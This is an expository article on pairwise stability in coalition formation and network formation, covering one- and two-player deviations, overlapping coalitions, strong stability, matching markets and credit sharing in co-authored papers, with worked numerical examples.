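# Pairwise Stability in Coalition Formation: One-Player and Two-Player Deviations and the Reactions They Provoke

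## What is a coalition structure, and when is it called stable?

In game theory, a coalition is a group of players who act together, and a coalition structure is a full description of who works with whom. The theory of coalition formation studies which structures self-interested players form and which ones last. Economists apply it to cartels, lobbies, customs unions and political parties, and computer scientists to robots and software agents that must work together on tasks. Pairwise stability is one of several tests for whether a structure will last. Roughly, a structure is pairwise stable if no single player gains by dropping ties and no two players both gain by rearranging theirs.

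Suppose each of three players can earn 2 working alone, any two can earn 5 together, and all three can earn 6 together. These numbers come from Apt and Radzik's *Stable partitions in coalitional games*. There are five possible coalition structures: everyone works alone, everyone works together, or one of the three possible pairs forms and leaves the third player alone. The group earns a total of 6 in the first two cases and 7 whenever a pair forms. A player's payoff is the amount that player receives.

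A deviation is a change that one player or a group makes to its own commitments without the consent of the others. It blocks the structure if every deviator ends strictly better off. When everyone works alone, players 1 and 2 can block by teaming up, since each then gets 2.5 instead of 2. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, a survey of the field, note that the classical theory uses blocking only to rule structures out. The theory usually leaves out what happens after the block. That omission is harmless in some games but serious in others, and much of the literature on pairwise stability with several coalitions per player is an attempt to repair it.

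### One coalition each, or several at once

In all five structures above, each player belongs to exactly one coalition. Such a structure is called a partition. Most of the classical theory assumes partitions, which is awkward because people routinely divide their time or money among several projects.

Chalkiadakis, Elkind and colleagues (2010), in *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions*, show that players can achieve less when coalitions must be disjoint. Suppose three players each have two days of work, and a task that needs three days pays 1. With disjoint coalitions, they complete at most one task, because they cannot split into two separate groups with three days each. If coalitions may overlap, player 2 can spend one day with player 1 and the other with player 3, and they complete two tasks. For a single player, the gap can be arbitrarily large. Someone with ten days can finish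 ten one-day tasks, but only one if each person may join just one coalition.

Chalkiadakis and colleagues describe such a structure by recording what fraction of their resources each player puts into each project, since listing each coalition's members is no longer enough. The two tasks in the example become (1, ½, 0) and (0, ½, 1). The only constraint is that no player's fractions add up to more than 1. A player can divide a day in infinitely many ways, so there are infinitely many overlapping structures, compared with five partitions.

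Other models of overlap are coarser. *The Authorship Dilemma* (Ackerman and Brânzei, 2012) gives each researcher indivisible "coins" of effort, each of which goes into one paper. In *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions* (Cohen, 2026), each player chooses which of several rooms to enter without rationing anything, like a consultant who joins one team in finance and another in logistics.

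### Who decides how a coalition divides its earnings

So far the example leaves open how two players split their 5, and the answer matters a great deal for stability.

Suppose first that members can divide their earnings however they like. Players 1 and 2 have formed a pair that earns 5, and player 3 earns 2 alone. One of the partners receives at most 2.5. Player 3 can offer that partner 2.7 and keep 2.3, which leaves both better off, so the pair breaks up. No structure is stable, however the players divide the money. Every two players must together receive at least 5, or they would gain by forming a pair. Adding this condition over the three possible pairs counts each player twice, so the three players must receive at least 7.5 in total, but they can earn at most 7.

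Now suppose a rule imposes equal shares, so that players 1 and 2 get 2.5 each and player 3 gets 2. Player 3 would still prefer to have a partner, but neither of the others would gain by switching, because each would still get 2.5. If all three worked together, each would get 2, so nobody would gain from that either. The structure is therefore stable, although each coalition can earn the same total as before.

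Both assumptions appear in the literature. Chalkiadakis and colleagues let members of a coalition divide its earnings freely but forbid payments to anyone who contributed nothing to it, so player 3 cannot receive a share of what players 1 and 2 earn together. In *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division*, Bloch (1996) assumes a fixed sharing rule. He admits that this is very restrictive but accepts it to focus on which coalitions form.

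In some settings the fixed rule is realistic. Ackerman and Brânzei study credit for scientific papers, where readers assume that the first author did a standard share of the work, whatever the real split. In one of their examples, player 1 has two coins of effort, of sizes 3 and 1, and player 2 has one coin of size 2. A paper's value is the square of the total effort in it, and whoever contributes the larger coin is first author. Suppose the first author gets 80% of the credit. The players could combine the coins of sizes 3 and 2 in a paper worth 25, while player 1 uses the small coin on a solo paper worth 1. Player 1 then gets 21 and player 2 gets 5. Or they could combine the coins of sizes 2 and 1 in a paper worth 9, with player 2 as first author, while player 1 uses the large coin on a solo paper. Player 1 then gets 10.8 and player 2 gets 7.2. Player 2 prefers the second option, even though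 the first brings the two players 26 in total and the second only 18. If credit were money, player 1 could pay player 2 to join the big paper and both would be better off, but authors cannot transfer credit this way.

### Whether outsiders matter

A game is hedonic if players care only about who is in their own coalition. The idea goes back to *Hedonic Coalitions* (Greenberg and Dreze, 1980), which studied people with personal preferences for belonging to particular groups. The three-player game with equal shares is hedonic. A player working alone gets 2 whether or not the other two team up, and so is indifferent between those two structures. Standard hedonic games also assume that coalitions are disjoint.

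Often, though, how outsiders group themselves affects everyone else. Economists call such effects externalities. Ray and Vohra give the example of firms that sell the same good and can merge into cartels. With a straight-line demand curve and constant unit costs, each cartel earns $K/(m+1)^2$, where $m$ is the number of competing cartels, counting a lone firm as a cartel of one, and $K$ depends on demand and costs. If $K$ is 144 and there are three firms, each earns 9 when they compete separately. If firms 1 and 2 merge, the two remaining competitors earn 16 each, so the merged firms get 8 each while firm 3 goes from 9 to 16 without doing anything. If all three merge, they earn 36, or 12 each.

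The earnings of a firm on its own therefore depend on what the other two are doing. Bloch concludes that players who form a coalition must take into account how outsiders will react, which they don't need to do in a hedonic game.

### Who is allowed to move

A coalition structure is stable if no permitted deviation is worthwhile. Tests of stability differ mainly in how many players may deviate together. *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (Bogomolnaia and Jackson, 2002) sets out several of the standard tests for hedonic games.

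When only one player moves at a time, the basic test is Nash stability. A partition is Nash stable if no player would be better off leaving their coalition to join another or to work alone while everyone else stays put. Suppose players 1 and 2 work well together and don't want player 3 to join them, but player 3 wants to. The structure with 1 and 2 together and 3 alone is not Nash stable, because player 3 can join without their consent.

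That assumption is odd for the many groups that choose their members. A partition is individually stable if no player can gain by moving to a coalition whose members all accept the newcomer, which they do if they end up no worse off. Players 1 and 2 would refuse player 3, so their structure is individually stable. Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe (2023), in *Single-Agent Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, compare this consent requirement to the unanimity that bodies like the EU and NATO require for new members. Every Nash stable partition is also individually stable, since a veto can only remove deviations. Brandt and colleagues also consider a veto for the coalition that the player leaves. In all these versions, players are short-sighted and move if doing so makes them better off immediately, without considering what might follow.

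Under pairwise stability, one player can move alone or two can move together. Suppose instead that each player earns 1 alone, 3 in a pair and 2 in the group of three. When all three work together, a player who leaves alone drops from 2 to 1, so the structure passes both one-player tests. But players 1 and 2 can leave together and earn 3 each, so it is not pairwise stable.

The core consists of the outcomes that no group of any size can block. Suppose each player earns 2 alone, 1.5 in a pair, and 3 in a group of three, perhaps because the job needs three people. If everyone is working alone, no player gains by moving individually and no pair gains by forming, so the structure is pairwise stable. It is not in the core, because all three players gain by joining up at once.

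*Quantifying Core Stability Relaxations in Hedonic Games* (2024) uses a graded test from Fanelli and colleagues (2021), in which a partition is q-size stable if no coalition of at most q players blocks it. Setting q to 2 gives the one-or-two-player test for partitions, setting it to the total number of players gives the core, and values in between give intermediate tests.

A structure can be in the core and still fail Nash stability, so the tests in this section do not run in order of strictness. In the earlier example with the unwelcome player 3, players 1 and 2 already have the partner they want and no one else, so no group that includes either of them will block, and the structure is in the core. It fails Nash stability because a Nash deviation lets a player enter a coalition over the members' objections, whereas a block requires everyone in the new coalition to gain.

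Some games have no structure that passes any of these tests. Aziz and Savani (2016), in *Hedonic games*, use a standard example in which each of three players prefers any pair to being alone, and being alone to the group of three. Player 1 would rather be with 2 than with 3, player 2 with 3 than with 1, and player 3 with 1 than with 2. If all three are together, any of them gains by leaving. If all are alone, any two gain by pairing up. If 1 and 2 are a pair, player 2 prefers to join player 3, who is alone and so accepts. Player 3 then leaves for player 1, and player 1 leaves for player 2, which restores the first pair.

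### What happens to the other projects

When coalitions are disjoint and there are no externalities, a player considering a deviation can ignore how the old coalition would react, because nothing its remaining members do can affect the player's payoff after leaving.

When coalitions overlap, a player who quits one project may still share others with the partners she left. Cohen's version of Nash stability holds everyone else's choice of projects fixed, so a consultant who leaves the finance team keeps her place in logistics. Ackerman and Brânzei assume a harsher reaction, in which a partner who loses one project to a deviation drops the rest as well.

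Chalkiadakis and colleagues illustrate the problem with two construction companies that are partners on a university campus and a hospital. Company 1 has 75% of its resources in the hospital and 25% in the campus. Company 2 has about two thirds in the campus and one third in the hospital. Company 2 is unhappy with its share of the profits and considers abandoning the campus for a more lucrative third project, which might leave the campus unfinished. It wants to stay in the hospital project and would contribute as much there as before. Would company 1 keep working with company 2 at the hospital, or use whatever means it has to force company 2 out? And if company 2 only scaled back its work on the campus, how much of the campus profit could it still expect?

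## Why does the test cover one player and two players, and what does it miss beyond two?

Company 2 can leave the campus without anyone's permission, but it can't start a project with a third company unless that company agrees. Pairwise stability therefore tests deviations by one player and by two. *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks* (Jackson and Wolinsky, 1996) introduced the definition for networks, which consist of links between two players, such as friendships, trade agreements or joint papers. A player can have several links at once, so a network is a simple case of overlapping coalitions in which every project has exactly two members.

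### Cutting a link and forming one

Write $g$ for the network, $ij$ for a link between players $i$ and $j$, and $Y_i(g)$ for player $i$'s payoff. Adding the link $ij$ gives the network $g+ij$, and cutting it gives $g-ij$. A network is pairwise stable if it meets two conditions:

- For every link $ij$ in $g$, $Y_i(g) \geq Y_i(g-ij)$ and $Y_j(g) \geq Y_j(g-ij)$.
- For every link $ij$ missing from $g$, if $Y_i(g+ij) > Y_i(g)$, then $Y_j(g+ij) < Y_j(g)$.

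The first condition requires that neither player gains by cutting a link between them, because either can cut it alone. The second requires that if one player would strictly gain from adding a missing link, the other would strictly lose and so refuse it.

This requirement for a successful deviation is slightly weaker than the usual one, under which every deviator must end strictly better off. Jackson and Wolinsky assume that a new link forms if it would help player 1 and make no difference to player 2. They also consider the stricter version, in which both must gain. More networks are stable under that version, but they report that most of their discussion doesn't depend on which version is used.

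The second condition also compares each player's payoffs separately. Suppose a link would bring player 1 a gain of 5 and player 2 a loss of 1. Player 2 refuses, although player 1 could pay player 2 a sum of 2 and leave both better off. For settings where players can make such payments, Jackson and Wolinsky define a variant in which a link forms whenever it raises the two players' combined payoff. They leave the condition on cutting alone, since a player who cuts a link needs nobody's agreement and so has nobody to pay. (One could object that a partner might pay to keep the link. They mention this too, and say that their results survive if one changes the first condition to match.)

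### What goes wrong without one half of the test

A test that covered only single players would miss obvious gains. The standard illustration is a game that Roger Myerson proposed in 1991. *A Survey of Models of Network Formation* (Jackson, 2003) calls it in a way the simplest one could come up with. All players simultaneously write down the names of those they want to link with, and a link forms if two players have named each other.

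Suppose there are two players, who earn 1 each without a link and 2 each with one. If neither names the other, neither can form the link alone, because naming someone who hasn't named you has no effect. The empty network is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player gains by changing only their own choice. The same argument works for any number of players and for links of any value, so the one-player test can never rule out the empty network. The two-player test rules it out in this example, because the two players can name each other at the same time and both earn more.

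We can get this result without joint moves, but only with stronger assumptions than one might expect. In the two-player example, naming the other player can't hurt, and it helps if the other player names you by mistake. So a player who allows for even a small chance of mistakes should name the other. Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç (2008), in *Pairwise-stability and Nash equilibria in network formation*, give a three-player example where this reasoning fails. Players 2 and 3 would each raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by linking with each other. But player 1 names both of them, and neither wants to link with player 1. Player 3 might mistakenly name only player 2, or might name both player 1 and player 2. In the second case, player 2 would end up with −2 by naming player 3. When the two mistakes are equally likely, player 2 does better to name nobody.

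The link comes back if players are much less likely to make mistakes that hurt them more. Player 3 loses something straight away by naming player 1 but nothing by naming only player 2, so player 2 can expect the harmless mistake and should name player 3. An equilibrium that survives such mistakes is called proper. Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç prove that a proper equilibrium network has no missing link that both players want, provided that no player is indifferent to any change in their own links. I find the two-player test easier to believe than this theory of errors, but the result shows that the two approaches can agree.

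A test for new links alone has the opposite fault, because a network could pass it even if a player were stuck in a harmful link. In Jackson and Wolinsky's connections model, players benefit from their friends and, to a lesser extent, from friends of friends, but each link reduces the payoff of both players it joins. Suppose a friend adds 0.5 to a player's payoff, a friend of a friend adds 0.25, and each link subtracts 0.6. Four players form a star, with player 1 in the centre and the other three linked only to player 1. Each outer player gets 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.6 = 0.4. Player 1 has three friends and three links, and so gets 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3.

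No two outer players want to add a link, since each would gain only 0.25 from being closer to the other and lose 0.6 on the link itself. But player 1 does better by cutting one link, and better still by cutting all of them, so the star fails the one-player test. It fails even though its total payoff of 0.9 is the highest any network can reach with these numbers.

### Co-authors who take on too much

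The two-player half can also break up an arrangement that works well for everyone. In Jackson and Wolinsky's co-author model, each researcher has one unit of time and divides it equally among their joint papers. A paper's value to each of its two authors depends on the time both put in, plus a bonus for working together that shrinks as either gets busier. If player $i$ has $n_i$ papers, then

$$u_i(g)=\sum_{j:\,ij\in g}\left(\frac{1}{n_i}+\frac{1}{n_j}+\frac{1}{n_i n_j}\right),$$

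and a player with no papers gets 0.

Four researchers work in two separate pairs, player 1 with player 2 and player 3 with player 4. Each has one paper and gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If players 2 and 3 start a paper together while keeping their old ones, player 2 gets ½ + 1 + ½ = 2 from the old paper and ½ + ½ + ¼ = 1.25 from the new one, for a total of 3.25. Player 3 gets the same. Players 1 and 4 fall to 2 because their partners now split their time between two papers. The total for all four drops from 12 to 10.5, but players 2 and 3 both gain and the link is theirs to form, so the original pairs are not stable.

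It doesn't stop there. Players 1 and 4 now have spare capacity for each other, and the remaining pairs follow:

| Step | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate pairs | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 and 3 link | 2 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 2 | 10.5 |
| 1 and 4 link | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 1 and 3 link | 2.78 | 2 | 2.78 | 2 | 9.56 |
| 2 and 4 link | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 9.33 |

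Each new link makes the two players who form it better off, but by the end everyone works with everyone and earns less than at the start. This network is pairwise stable because anyone who cuts a single link earns 2 instead of 2.33, and it is the only such network with four players. Jackson and Wolinsky's explanation is that authors only partly consider the harm a new paper does to their existing co-authors.

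Players 1 and 2 could still each go from 2.33 back to 3 by cutting every link except the one between them. Jackson and Wolinsky's definition doesn't allow this, because it lets two players add a link but not drop others at the same time. They point out that if a pair could do both at once, no network in the co-author model would be stable. In this example, when players 1 and 2 leave, players 3 and 4 are left with each other and also earn 3, and the process can start again.

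The two-player test has two versions. The narrow version lets a pair add one link and make no other change. The broad version, which is what "pairwise stable" means for coalition structures here, lets two players rearrange their ties together. With four co-authors, one network is stable under the narrow version and none is stable under the broad one.

### Cutting several links at once

The narrow definition also limits single players, because it checks only one cut at a time. That can matter when links are worth more together than apart. Suppose a manufacturer buys one part from each of two suppliers and earns 1. With only one of the parts, it can't make anything and earns 0. If it drops both suppliers and switches to a different product, it earns 2. Neither cut is worthwhile alone, so the network can pass Jackson and Wolinsky's test even though the manufacturer would gain by making both.

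It is hard to justify ignoring cases where one player cuts several links at once by saying that coordination is difficult, since that player acts alone. A stronger test, pairwise Nash equilibrium, includes these cases. A network passes if it is a Nash equilibrium of Myerson's game and no missing link would make one player better off without making the other worse off. The test therefore allows a single player to cut any number of links at once, but still allows two players to add only one.

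Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç work out exactly when the extra checks make no difference. Define a link's marginal value to a player as what the player would lose by cutting it, and the joint value of a set of links as what the player would lose by cutting them all. In symbols, for a set $\ell$ of player $i$'s links,

$$mu_i(g,\ell)=u_i(g)-u_i(g-\ell).$$

The two tests pick out the same networks if and only if there is some number $\alpha \geq 0$ such that, in every pairwise stable network, for every player and every set of that player's links,

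$$mu_i(g,\ell)\;\geq\;\alpha\sum_{ij\in\ell} mu_i(g,ij).$$

In a pairwise stable network, nobody gains from cutting a single link, so every term on the right is at least zero. The condition then guarantees that the joint value is also at least zero, so nobody gains from cutting several links. For the manufacturer, each link has a marginal value of 1 but the two links have a joint value of −1, so no $\alpha$ satisfies the condition.

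Both of Jackson and Wolinsky's models meet the condition. In the network where all four co-authors work together, a player who cuts one link ends with a payoff of 2, one who cuts two ends with 1.67, and one who cuts all three ends with 0. Each further cut lowers the player's payoff, so checking single cuts was enough. But pairwise Nash equilibrium also misses the move that breaks up this network, because that move requires two players to cut links together.

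### Groups of three or more

The test misses gains that no pair can achieve by itself. In the earlier example of a job that needs three people, working alone was pairwise stable but outside the core. The same can happen with links. Suppose three players earn 1 each alone or in pairs, but 2 each once links connect all three. The first link leaves its two players at 1, so neither has a reason to form it, even though a second link would then double everyone's payoff.

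A test with any limit on group size can miss changes that need a larger group. If a job needs ten people and brings nothing to a smaller group, a test that stops at nine will miss it. In 1997, Bhaskar Dutta and Suresh Mutuswami removed the limit with what is now called strong stability. In Jackson's version, a group $S$ can add any links between its own members and cut any links that involve at least one member. A network is strongly stable if no group can make a set of such changes that leaves at least one member better off and none worse off. In Dutta and Mutuswami's version, a group's changes count against stability only if every member gains.

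Jackson calls the difference fairly minor, but it can determine whether a network is stable. Suppose two linked players earn 12 in total, three players joined by two links earn 13, and three players joined by all three links earn 12. Connected players share equally, and a player with no links earns 0. If only players 1 and 2 are linked, they get 6 each and player 3 gets nothing. Player 3 would gain by taking player 2's place, and player 1 would still get 6. In Jackson's version, players 1 and 3 can make this change, so the network is unstable. In Dutta and Mutuswami's version, the network is strongly stable because player 1 wouldn't gain from the change and no player can get more than 6 in any network.

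Letting larger groups deviate often can't lead players to the network with the highest total, which here has two links. Jackson and Wolinsky use this kind of example to show why. The argument doesn't require equal shares, only a sharing rule that treats players in the same position alike and gives each connected group exactly what it earns. Two linked players still get 6 each, and three players with all three links still get 4 each. With two links, the player in the middle must get at least 6, or they would cut a link. That leaves at most 7 for the two players at the ends, or 3.5 each, so they would link to each other to get 4 each. The best network therefore isn't pairwise stable under any such rule, and allowing more deviations can't make it stable, because that can only remove networks from the stable set.

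In *Strongly stable networks*, Jackson and van den Nouweland find that if any networks survive every group deviation, they are the same networks that maximise total value. They also show that one can test whether such strongly stable networks exist by taking the case where connected players share equally and checking whether a related cooperative game has a non-empty core. In the example, that core is empty for the same reason as in Apt and Radzik's game. The three players would need at least 18 in total to satisfy every pair, but they can earn at most 13. So no strongly stable network exists in the version with indifferent deviators.

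The usual trouble with strong stability is that often nothing passes the test. Jackson also suggests that the test may be too demanding, because players who consider how others will react might not make a deviation that looks profitable at first.

A group's deviation may also fail because its own members deviate again. Two firms that agree to cut output and push up the price both gain, but each would then gain more by quietly raising its output again. One can argue that only self-enforcing deviations should count, meaning those after which no member wants to deviate again alone. Shinohara (2020), in *Coalitional equilibria in non-cooperative games with strategic substitutes*, studies what larger groups can do under this restriction. In his games, each player chooses a number, such as an output level, and cares about the others' choices only through some summary of them, such as their total.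 A rise in that summary never raises a player's own best choice, and it either always helps players or always harms them. Examples include firms competing over output and people donating privately to a public good.

Shinohara proves that in these games, whichever groups can form, self-enforcing group deviations rule out only outcomes that one-player deviations already rule out. Group deviations can sometimes rule out more under a looser condition, which requires only that no member wants to go back to their original choice.

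This doesn't justify the pairwise test in general. When three players leave solo work for the trio that pays 2 each, nobody wants to go back to earning 1, so the deviation is self-enforcing, yet the test misses it. The two players in Myerson's game who name each other are in the same position. Checking larger groups adds little when their members are tempted to cheat on each other, but much more when they need each other.

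### When it is enough to check pairs

In a matching market, the players fall into two sides, such as firms and workers, and links form only between sides. The usual test is the broad one, which lets a firm and a worker link up and drop other partners at the same time. Two people can do the same in the stable roommates problem, where everyone needs a single partner.

In a market where firms can employ several workers each and every worker has at most one job, a firm's preferences are substitutable if any worker it would hire from a large pool of candidates is also someone it would hire from any smaller part of that pool that includes them. Pycia (2010), in *Stability and Preference Alignment in Matching and Coalition Formation*, gives the example of a household whose preferences aren't substitutable. It might like to hire an expert cook and an expert chauffeur, but if the chauffeur isn't available,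 it may prefer to replace the cook with a generalist who can both cook and drive.

Suppose a household gets 5 from a generalist, 3 from either of two experts (a cook and a chauffeur) alone, 4 from the generalist with one expert, and 8 from the two experts together. Hiring all three is too expensive. The household currently employs the generalist, and both experts would rather work there than where they are now. No pair blocks, because the household would get at most 4 by hiring just one expert, less than the 5 it gets now. But the household and both experts would all gain if the experts replaced the generalist. The pairwise test misses this deviation because it takes three players.

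With substitutable preferences this can't happen. Assume that nobody is indifferent between two options, that workers care only about which firm employs them, and that no single player wants to drop a partner. Suppose some group could gain by rearranging its matches. Let a firm in that group choose from its current workers and the proposed new ones. It must pick at least one newcomer. Otherwise it would keep the workers it has, and the deviation wouldn't be an improvement. By substitutability, it would still want that newcomer if she were the only applicant. She prefers this firm to her current job, since she agreed to the deviation. So the firm and the newcomer can block as a pair, and whenever a group can block, some pair can too.

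When both sides can have several partners, as with consultants and client companies, substitutable preferences on both sides are no longer enough for this argument, because a consultant may accept a client only as part of a package. Suppose a consultant has time for two clients, and her current ones are worth 5 and 4 to her. She would exchange both for clients worth 10 and 3, but she wouldn't drop either of them for the client worth 3 alone.

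The argument goes through under these conditions:

- Players care only about their own partners, and are never indifferent between two sets of partners.
- Preferences on one side, say the companies', are substitutable.
- Preferences on the other side satisfy a stronger condition: if a consultant would keep a client as part of one set of clients, she would also want that client when her current set is worse, dropping others if necessary.
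- A group deviation counts only if no member would want to drop a partner afterwards.

As before, a company that gains from the group's deviation must want at least one of its new consultants even if she comes alone. The deviation gives that consultant a better set of clients, which includes the company and which she wants to keep in full. By the stronger condition, she also wants the company given her current clients, so the two of them can block without the rest of the group.

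The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose there are two companies and two consultants, and in each possible contract one side gains 3 and the other loses 1. Each player has two possible contracts, and would gain from one and lose from the other. No pair will sign, because one of them would lose. If all four players sign all four contracts, each gains 3 − 1 = 2. Each contract's value doesn't depend on the others, so preferences meet even the stronger condition, but the whole group can still gain where no pair can. After signing, though, every player would want to drop the contract that loses them 1. The pairwise test has therefore missed a real opportunity only if the players can hold each other to the deal.

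### The case for stopping at two

Jackson and Wolinsky chose their test because it is weak but still covers both cutting and forming links. They don't claim that it is more compelling than the alternatives. A weak test suited their aim of showing that the best network is often unstable, because a network that fails it will also fail any stricter test that includes the same deviations. A network that passes may still be unstable, and Jackson describes pairwise stability as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a network to last.

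Stopping at two players is also practical, because two people can reach an agreement in one conversation, while ten people have to find each other, agree on a plan and trust everyone to carry it out. Shinohara notes that geography, law or politics may prevent some players from communicating, so only certain groups can form. Jackson thinks strong stability makes most sense in small settings where players know a lot about each other's payoffs and can coordinate. It might suit agreements between a few large firms, but not friendships in a large society.

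The checks are also far easier. With 20 players there are 190 possible links, and the narrow test needs one comparison of networks for each. In Myerson's game, each player can choose from $2^{19}$ lists of names, or about half a million, and over a million groups could deviate together. Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç note that finding a player's best list is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast for every large case.

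Finally, the test doesn't depend on the order in which players make offers. One can instead model the negotiation as a game with explicit rules, as Robert Aumann and Myerson did in 1988. In their game, pairs decide one after another whether to link, and those who declined can reconsider if a later pair links. Jackson objects that details such as the order of the pairs can change which network forms, and that there is rarely a good reason to pick one order over another.

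I think these arguments justify stopping at two players better than they justify the limit of one link at a time. Two co-authors who can agree to start a paper can presumably also agree to drop their other papers, and a manufacturer can leave two suppliers without anyone's help. The one-link limit makes the test simpler and lets more networks pass, but the difficulty of coordinating doesn't explain it.

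The argument from consent is also weaker for coalitions than for networks. Each link joins two players, so pairs can build any network one link at a time. But a project may need three members from the start, in which case no pair can create it.

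## How is pairwise stability defined when players belong to several coalitions?

Every project in Ackerman and Brânzei's model of joint research has one or two members, so the problem of three-person projects doesn't arise. The model resembles a network with papers as links, except that two players can share several papers at once, each paper takes a definite amount of effort from each author, and each player has limited effort to give.

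### Coins, papers and credit

As in the earlier example, players own indivisible coins of effort. Each project is a paper that uses either one coin or two coins from different players. A paper's weight $w$ is the total size of its coins, and the paper earns $w^d$, where $d$ is a fixed number above 1. Ackerman and Brânzei also allow a constant multiplier, which doesn't affect the comparisons below.

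Because $d$ is above 1, coins earn more when they are combined in one paper. Two coins of size 1 earn 2 in total as separate papers and $2^d$ as a joint paper, which is 4 if $d$ is 2. If $d$ were 1, they would earn 2 either way and nobody would have a reason to collaborate.

The first author of a joint paper receives a share $\varphi$ of the credit it earns, and the second author receives $1-\varphi$. The value of $\varphi$ is the same for every paper and is at least ½ and less than 1. A share of ½ represents alphabetical order, from which readers can't tell who did more. A higher share represents ordering by contribution, with the owner of the larger coin listed first. If $\varphi$ is 0.8, someone who puts a coin of size 3 next to a coin of size 2 has done 60% of the work but gets 80% of the credit.

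Every coin is in some paper, either alone or with a partner's coin, so two players who start a joint paper must take coins out of papers they already have. In Jackson and Wolinsky's co-author model, players can add a paper and keep their old ones at a lower value, but in the coin model an old paper either continues unchanged or ends. If two players could not end their existing joint papers, they could use only the coins in their solo papers, so the narrow one-link test would cover very few deviations here.

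### The definition with one coin each

Suppose first that each player has a single coin. Write $w_i$ for the size of player $i$'s coin and $u_i$ for player $i$'s payoff. A structure is pairwise stable if it meets two conditions:

- For every player $i$, $u_i \geq w_i^d$.
- For every two players $i$ and $j$ with $w_i \geq w_j$, either $u_i \geq \varphi(w_i+w_j)^d$ or $u_j \geq (1-\varphi)(w_i+w_j)^d$.

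The first condition means that no player would rather work alone. The second means that no two players would both be strictly better off writing a paper together.

A player with one coin must leave their current paper to join a new one. The definition therefore lets two players drop their current partners and team up in a single move, as in the roommates problem. It doesn't need to specify how the abandoned partners react, because they share no other paper with the players who left and so have nothing to withdraw.

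### Who works with whom

Ackerman and Brânzei apply this definition to a community with two kinds of players, heavy ones with a coin of size 1 and light ones with a smaller coin. They prove that the credit share can determine which kinds collaborate. With $d=2$ and light coins of size 0.3, a heavy player earns 1 alone and a light player earns 0.09. The table gives the first and second authors' payoffs for each possible joint paper.

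| First author's share | Two heavy | Heavy first, light second | Two light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 and 2 | 0.845 and 0.845 | 0.18 and 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 and 0.8 | 1.352 and 0.338 | 0.288 and 0.072 |
| 0.96 | 3.84 and 0.16 | 1.622 and 0.068 | 0.346 and 0.014 |

With equal credit, players collaborate only with others of the same weight. Two heavy players get 2 each by working together instead of 1 each alone, and two light players get 0.18 each instead of 0.09. A light player would like to work with a heavy one, but the heavy player would get only 0.845, less than the 1 it gets alone.

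At 0.8, players work together only in pairs of one heavy and one light player. The second author on a paper by two heavy players would get 0.8, less than the 1 from a solo paper, and the second author on a paper by two light players would get 0.072, less than the 0.09 from a solo paper. On a mixed paper both authors gain, because the heavy player's large share of a slightly better paper is worth more than a solo paper, and the light player's small share is worth more than 0.09.

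At 0.96, nobody collaborates, because the second author would always do better alone. Even a light player who joins a heavy one gets only 0.068.

The same comparisons give the exact boundaries. A heavy player accepts a light partner once $1.69\varphi$ exceeds 1, at about $\varphi = 0.59$. The second of two equals leaves once $\varphi$ passes 0.75, and a light player stops joining heavy ones at about 0.95. The theorem covers shares below 0.59, between 0.75 and 0.95, and above 0.95. Between 0.59 and 0.75, the stable outcome can depend on which other players are available. At 0.65, one heavy and one light player with no alternatives would work together. With two of each, the heavy players would pair up, since even the second author would get 1.4, compared with 1.1 as first author on a mixed paper.

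The result that only equals collaborate also depends on the size of the light coins. If they were 0.5, a heavy player would get 1.125 from a mixed paper with equal credit, and so would accept a light partner when no heavy one was available.

For a community of two heavy and two light players, the papers earn a total of 4.36 at a share of 0.5, 3.38 at 0.8 and 2.18 at 0.96. Ackerman and Brânzei emphasise that the hardest project, which needs both heavy coins, gets done under alphabetical order. This is a surprising advantage of a convention that people often criticise for giving equal credit for unequal work.

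Alphabetical order limits how unfair the credit can be. With $d=2$ and equal shares, the author with the larger coin stays only if half the joint paper is worth at least as much as a solo paper, so the larger coin can be at most about 71% of the total. The other author then does at least 29% of the work for 50% of the credit, an excess of at most 21 percentage points. If the first author's share is 0.75 instead, a joint paper by two players with equal coins can be stable even though the first author gets 75% of the credit for half the work, an excess of 25 points. The second author gets exactly what a solo paper would bring and so has no reason to leave.

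All of this takes the credit convention as given. *The evolution of scientific credit* (Handfield and Zollman, 2026) models how such conventions evolve and when they stop researchers from publishing together.

### The definition with several coins each

When players have several coins, they can belong to several projects at once. Ackerman and Brânzei then call a structure pairwise stable if it meets these conditions:

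- No player can end strictly better off by dropping one or more projects.
- No two players can both end strictly better off by rearranging the projects between themselves, while possibly dropping projects with others.

The two players can end some of their joint papers, start new ones, and swap the coins they put into them, all in one move.

In the earlier example, player 1 has coins of sizes 3 and 1, player 2 has one coin of size 2, and $d$ is 2. Three structures are possible. The table gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's under three credit shares.

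| Structure | Share 0.5 | Share 0.6 | Share 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All coins alone | 10 and 4 | 10 and 4 | 10 and 4 |
| Coins 3 and 2 together, coin 1 alone | 13.5 and 12.5 | 16 and 10 | 21 and 5 |
| Coins 1 and 2 together, coin 3 alone | 13.5 and 4.5 | 12.6 and 5.4 | 10.8 and 7.2 |

At a share of 0.8, both joint structures are pairwise stable, even though the big paper brings the two players more in total. Neither player wants to go back to working alone, and any switch from one joint paper to the other would make one of them worse off.

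At 0.6, the small joint paper is no longer stable. If the players replace it with the big one, player 1 goes from 12.6 to 16 and player 2 from 5.4 to 10. But they have to end the small paper and start the big one at the same time. Ending the small paper first would leave them with 10 and 4, which is worse for both, and player 2 has no spare coin to start the big paper first. The small paper would therefore pass a stability test that allowed only one change at a time.

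With equal shares, the small paper is stable under Ackerman and Brânzei's definition because both players must strictly gain from a deviation. Player 2 would much prefer the big paper, but player 1 gets 13.5 either way. Under Jackson and Wolinsky's rule for new links, an indifferent partner goes along with the change, so the small paper would not last if the players could swap papers in one move.

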